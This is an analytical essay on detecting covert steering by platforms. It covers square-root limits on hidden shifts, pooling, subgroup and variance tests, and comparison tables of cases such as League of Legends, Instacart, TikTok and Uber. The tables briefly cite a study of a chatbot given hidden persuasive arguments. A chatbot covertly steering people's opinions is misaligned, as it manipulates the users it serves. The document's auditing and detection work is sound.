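Logs of randomized tests don't help if the platform applies a rule to everyone. Many drivers believe that Uber sends fewer jobs to people who turn jobs down. An investigator with access to a copy of the system could check this by running a real ride request twice, changing only one driver's record of refusals. If both runs use the same random draws, any difference in the result must come from that record. The investigator would need to repeat this with many requests to find out how often the record matters, but the comparisons would contain almost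 no noise.

Code could reveal the rule directly if someone had written it down. In a modern feed, the code may do little more than rank posts by a model's score, and investigators would then have to run the model to see which posts it scores highly. Even the highest level of access does not establish intent, and investigators also need proof that they have the code in use, since a company could publish one version and run another.

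### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Platforms have legitimate privacy reasons to limit access. A driver's file shows where they were on thousands of days, and a log of what people watched could reveal their health, religion or sexuality. Binns and colleagues had Worker Info Exchange process the raw files on one laptop in its office, and worked with copies that had no names or email addresses. This lowers the risk, but a detailed enough travel history can still identify someone. Rerunning a system could be safer, because the platform can keep the personal data and return only totals.

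Platforms argued that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly. According to Bruns's notes, Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data to paying customers. That reply is strong for public posts, since X sold comparable access for $5,000 a month or more, but weaker for internal records that no customer can buy. For those records, the EU requires strict security standards and a data protection assessment, which is partly why applications are so hard to complete.

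Trade secrets are harder to reconcile with public proof. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the Irish regulator has to weigh a platform's confidentiality concerns before it requests data. A ranking system's code may be very valuable to a competitor, and spammers could use it to push their posts up the feed. An assignment log is much less sensitive, since it can list who was in each group without revealing how the software works.

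Companies can also show their secrets to a few people in private, as Electronic Arts did in the difficulty lawsuit, but everyone else must then trust the result. To try to avoid this, the EU requires researchers to promise to publish their results free of charge, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The data will usually remain restricted, so other researchers may have to apply for the same access to check the analysis. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that such work may need new forms of peer review.

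## How much steering chance can hide: the cases compared

An investigator with an assignment log or a copy of the system can look for steering directly. Everyone else has to infer it from outcomes. Noise limits what they can infer, so noisier outcomes let a platform steer people further without much risk of detection.

### The limit for one user

Suppose a fair system makes a user lose with probability 1/2, and a steered system makes them lose with probability 1/2 + δ. The user records n independent outcomes and tests them. The best that any test can do follows in three steps:

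1. A test raises an alarm for a certain set of records. The gap between its detection rate (its power) and its false-alarm rate therefore cannot exceed the *total variation distance*, V, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of records.
2. V is awkward to calculate for long records, but the *relative entropy*, D, is easy. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the system is fair. For one outcome it equals −½ ln(1 − 4δ²), or about 2δ² if δ is small. Independent outcomes add up, so n of them give D ≈ 2nδ².
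3. By a result called Pinsker's inequality, V is at most √(D/2), which here is about δ√n.

Therefore, for any test and a small δ:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + δ√n

A platform can keep this gap below 10 percentage points by setting δ to 0.1/√n. It then changes n × δ = 0.1√n outcomes on average.

| Outcomes that the tester sees | Largest hidden shift | Outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percentage point | 1 |
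| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.01 points | 100 |
| 10 billion | 0.0001 points | 10,000 |

When the number of outcomes grows a hundredfold, the number the platform can change with little risk of detection grows only tenfold. A platform that accepts more risk can multiply the last two columns by a constant, but not by a large one. According to the sample-size formula, a test at the 5% level reaches 80% power when δ√n is about 1.4, so it would usually catch a platform that changed 14 times as many outcomes as the table allows.

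The limit applies to every possible test, so the user can't avoid it with a cleverer one. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves a matching result for two coins that are both close to fair. Telling them apart with 99% reliability requires a number of tosses on the order of one divided by the square of the difference in their chances of heads, and that many is also enough.

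### The square root law

The three steps come from research on secret radio messages. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, imagine Alice sending a message to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens for a transmission. (AWGN is a standard model of random radio noise.) If Willie listens n times, the total noise he hears strays from its average by an amount proportional to √n. Alice can hide a signal of about that strength, which carries a number of bits proportional to √n. If she sends more, either Willie detects her or Bob can't read the message reliably. This is the "square root law" of covert communication.

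Bash and colleagues also cite a version of this limit for messages hidden in files such as images, where a sender can safely alter only about √n of n symbols. This case is closer to steering, because a platform needs to change outcomes but doesn't need a receiver to decode them.

Applying the law to matches, feeds and prices is an analogy, since neither version is about platforms. Its serious weakness is that Alice can only add to the noise, while a platform often produces the noise itself. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*, explain that someone who can replace the noise and has a good model of it may hide much more, an amount proportional to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) likewise recommends taking square root results "with a pinch of salt", because they depend on what the model allows the sender to do.

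For example, a game company might predict before each match whether a player is about to quit. Its software could arrange a win if so and a loss if not. If the predictions split evenly, in an order that looks random to the player, the record will look like a series of fair coin tosses. No test of wins and losses alone could show that the company had arranged all 10,000 results. The limit therefore applies only to steering that changes the pattern of what users record. To detect steering that leaves the pattern unchanged, users would need the predictions, or at least the facts that the predictions depend on.

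### One user and a million users

A user with 10,000 outcomes and a δ of 0.001 loses about 10 more times than under a fair system, while luck alone typically moves the total by 50. No test with a 5% false-alarm rate could detect this steering more than 15% of the time. The usual two-sided test would detect it about 5.5% of the time, hardly more often than it would flag a fair system.

Together, a million such users lose an extra 10 million times. Chance typically shifts their combined total by only 50,000, so the excess is 200 times the usual variation and pooling their records would clearly reveal it. Pooling the records of about 200 of these users would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the steering.

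If the platform expected all million users to pool their records, it could safely change only about 10,000 outcomes, or one for every hundred users. At a dollar per changed outcome, it could take $10 million from users who test alone but only $10,000 from users who pool. Pooling reduces the platform's gain by a factor of 1,000, the square root of the number of users.

This calculation makes three assumptions, any of which could be false: that the platform pushes everyone the same way, that the baseline is exactly 50%, and that the pool contains complete records from typical users.

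### Users pushed in opposite directions

If the platform raises the loss rate to 50.1% for half of the million users and lowers it to 49.9% for the rest, the pooled rate stays at 50%, however many records people contribute. Similarly, in the test of X with artificial personas, the effects of age, gender and location largely cancelled out in the average.

Testers can check the variance instead of the average. Users' loss counts over 10,000 outcomes have a standard deviation of 50 in a fair system and about 51 with this steering. About 10,000 users would usually be enough to detect the increase, which is 50 times as many as when everyone is pushed the same way. But differences in skill also make loss counts vary more, so high variance in a game may not be due to steering.

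A subgroup test needs fewer users if testers can guess what separates the two halves. For instance, if the platform favours people who have never paid, comparing 100 payers with 100 non-payers would usually reveal it. Testing twenty guesses with a Bonferroni correction takes only about twice as many users as testing one.

The effect may also differ between subgroups in League of Legends, where Dupourqué's figure of 0.6 points is an average over all ranks. In *A bit of theory*, he recalls an earlier analysis of high-ranked players, whose chance of losing after a loss was about 2% higher than expected. The effect may be stronger among those players, but he calls that analysis quick, and his later method was better.

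### A few targeted users

If a platform steers only 1% of users, the pooled shift is a hundredth of the shift those users experience, and detecting it takes 10,000 times as many observations as it would if the platform steered everyone. Following up on suspicious records reduces the number needed. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (2016) studies the search for a biased coin in a large collection of mostly fair ones. If the searcher tosses every coin equally often and the bias is small, the number of tosses grows with the square of the biased coins' rarity, so making them ten times rarer means a hundred times as many tosses. A searcher who gives up early on coins that look fair can keep the growth proportional to rarity and needs only ten times as many.

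Users could copy the second method. Suppose 100 of 10,000 players lose 60% of their games because of steering, and everyone else loses 50%.

1. Everyone records 100 games. Those with at least 58 losses continue, which includes about 70 steered players and 660 others.
2. These 730 or so each record 400 new games. About 60 steered players and one unlucky one will lose at least 230 of them.

This takes about 1.3 million games in total, compared with 5 million if everyone recorded all 500. The second step has to use new games, as does any test prompted by a bad run.

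Follow-up can detect heavy steering of a few people. But if those 100 players lost only 50.1% of their games, none of them could play enough games to stand out.

### An unknown baseline

More data gives a better estimate of the actual loss rate but not of what the rate should be. If the fair rate could be anywhere from 49.9% to 50.1%, the platform in the million-user example can again hide all 10 million extra losses. The number of extra losses a platform can hide then grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, not to its square root.

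The same thing happens in radio. Bash and colleagues note that Alice can keep sending at a steady rate if the noise level fluctuates, even within known bounds, because Willie has no constant baseline. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) confirms that a steady rate is possible at a low risk of detection, though the rate falls towards zero as the risk Alice accepts approaches zero.

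Users don't need a baseline if they compare matched pairs. Suppose they suspect that a taxi app adds 50 cents for people with expensive phones, and fares typically differ from the average by $5. To detect the surcharge by comparing unrelated rides, they would need about 1,570 rides from each kind of phone. But if two people stand side by side and request the same ride at the same moment, much as the Instacart volunteers compared groceries, chance differences between their fares might typically be only about 50 cents, and ten pairs of requests would usually be enough.

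*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) updates the square root law and makes a similar point about noise. Willie first subtracts everything he can explain from what he hears, so what Alice can hide depends on the noise that is left rather than the total he started with. The result still requires Willie to know how strong the remaining noise is.

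### Reports from the aggrieved

A pool of volunteers' records can be badly biased even if it is large. If everyone plays 100 fair games, and people who lost more than half are twice as likely to submit their records, the pooled loss rate will be a little over 51%. That excess over 50% is more than ten times the tilt in the million-user example.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many individual complaints make sense only in combination with others, yet many reporting systems don't aggregate them. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how to aggregate reports when the only data are complaints. They compare each group's share of the complaints with its share of the population. They correct for the number of groups, and people can check the test results after every new report without inflating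 false alarms.

They tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, taking the reports in the order they arrived. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the method and threshold, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 612. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk.

The method needs an assumption about how readily each group complains. Suppose paying players are 10% of a game's players but file 25% of the complaints about rigging, which is 2.5 times their share. If they file at most twice as many complaints per real case as players in general, the game must be steering them at least 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 times as often as average. If they might file three times as many, the complaints don't show that the game steers them more often than average. Doctors can check at least some reported vaccine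 injuries, but nobody knows how many complaints about rigging are correct, so any figure for complaints per real case is a guess.

Random recruitment avoids the guess. Testers should choose people before anyone has looked at their results and collect complete records from all of them. Outsiders rarely have a list of a platform's users, but they could invite members of a survey panel recruited for another purpose. Records from a few hundred such people are better evidence than records from many thousands who came forward because they felt cheated.

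### A platform that adapts

A platform that knows about a test can stop steering until the test ends, or change something the test doesn't measure. If the testers respond by trying one measure after another, they will eventually find a false signal.

Fixing the test in advance prevents this, and testers can keep the plan secret by publishing only its hash until they finish. They don't have to predict how the platform will steer. Bash and colleagues prove their upper limit with a Willie who knows nothing about Alice's code and only measures the total power he receives. Similarly, a broad test, such as the variance test above, can detect many kinds of steering if the steering is strong enough.

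Steering is harder to detect when users don't know when it happens. Bash and colleagues (2015) point out that Alice can send more if Willie doesn't know when she will transmit, since he has to listen for longer. Suppose a platform steers for one unknown week a year. To detect this with a single test of the whole year, users would need 52 times as many outcomes per week as if they knew which week to test. If they instead plan a separate test for each week and correct for running 52 tests, they need only about 2.2 times as many.

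### What each case could detect

In the table, "detectable" means an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level unless otherwise noted. Several entries are estimates from published sample sizes.

| Case | Source of noise | Observations | Baseline known? | Smallest shift detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Legends streaks | Form, teammates, opponents | 178,500 games, 2,100 players | Roughly | About 0.5 points in the chance of losing after a loss |
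| EA difficulty lawsuit | Skill, opponents, luck in play | No match data | No | None |
| Activision's matchmaking test | Players' other reasons for leaving | Number of players not published | Yes, a control group | Not published |
| MapleStory Cubes | Random draws | About 275 million draws sold, no full public record | Not until March 2021 | With 299 failures, a player could reject a 1% chance |
| Instacart prices | Almost none at the same moment | 193 usable records | Yes, one price for all | Any price difference in the records, or about 1% between two halves of the shoppers |
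| TikTok before the 2024 election | Early viewing, supply of videos | 323 test accounts, about 394,000 videos | Disputed | Roughly 2 points, if identical accounts stray by 5 |
| X feed experiment | Differences between people | 4,965 people | Yes, the other feed | About 0.12 standard deviations for turning the algorithm on |
| TikTok outage, 2026 | The outage, the news | Public posts on several topics | Partly, from unrelated topics | Only a broad ban |
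| Companies selling open-weight models | Random choice of tokens | 250 answers on each side in the main simulations | Yes, the original model | Most altered versions, with median power of 77% |
| Chatbot with hidden arguments | Ordinary changes of opinion | 3,160 people | Yes, a control group | About 0.12 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for first answers |
| Uber drivers' pay | Hours, places, demand | 1.5 million trips, 114 drivers with both years | Only the year before | A 63:37 split between drivers whose pay fell and rose |

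The number of observations explains little of the difference between the cases. Instacart's 193 records showed more clearly whether people were treated unequally than 1.5 million Uber trips did, because prices recorded at the same time have almost no noise and everyone knew what equal treatment would look like.

Large counts can also overstate the evidence when the observations aren't independent. Ibrahim and colleagues' test accounts watched about 394,000 videos, but these came from 323 separate experiments. Treating every video as independent would put the smallest detectable shift at under half a point instead of roughly two points. The 1.5 million Uber trips have the same problem, because the comparison between years depends on 114 drivers.

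### What the cases settled

| Case | Access used | What it established | What stayed in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Legends streaks | Public match histories | No large loser's queue for players in general | Whether Riot targets a few players, and why results dip after a loss |
| EA difficulty lawsuit | Private explanations to the plaintiffs | The plaintiffs withdrew | What they saw, and whether it covers matchmaking |
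| Activision's matchmaking test | The company's own experiment | Fewer players returned in nine of ten skill groups | How large the effect was |
| MapleStory Cubes | Nexon's disclosure, then a regulator's inquiry | Impossible results and secret cuts to the odds | Whether Nexon broke the law |
| Instacart prices | Simultaneous screenshots, company emails | Different prices for the same item at once | Whether the tests raised average bills, and how brands chose discounts |
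| TikTok before the 2024 election | Test accounts | An unequal response to Democratic and Republican viewing | The cause, and whether anyone intended it |
| X feed experiment | Random assignment by outsiders | Turning the algorithm on moved some views to the right | Whether X intended it |
| TikTok outage, 2026 | Public posts, test messages | The failure affected unrelated topics too | Whether TikTok suppressed a small number of posts |
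| Companies selling open-weight models | Repeated questions, original models | 11 of 31 services differed from the original | Why, and whether the answers were worse |
| Chatbot with hidden arguments | Researchers wrote the instructions | The average effect was small | Whether it was above zero |
| Uber drivers' pay | Personal data requests | Hourly pay fell for 93 of 114 drivers | Whether dynamic pricing caused it |

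The firmest evidence of cause came from the three studies with random assignment: Activision's test, the X experiment and the study of hidden arguments. Outsiders ran two of these, so random assignment doesn't always require the platform's help. But outsiders could only assign things they controlled, such as which of X's two feeds people used. They could not assign Uber's drivers to the old pricing system or remove a single rule from TikTok's software.

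In the MapleStory and Instacart cases, evidence of purpose came from company documents. The tests of feeds had no such evidence, so even where the measured effect is clear, they do not establish whether it was intended.

More data of the same kind would help with only some of the disputes. A larger experiment could show whether hidden arguments have any effect on average, and a two-step search could be used to look for League of Legends players the system treats unusually badly. Data from another million Uber trips would measure the fall in pay more precisely but would not show what caused it.
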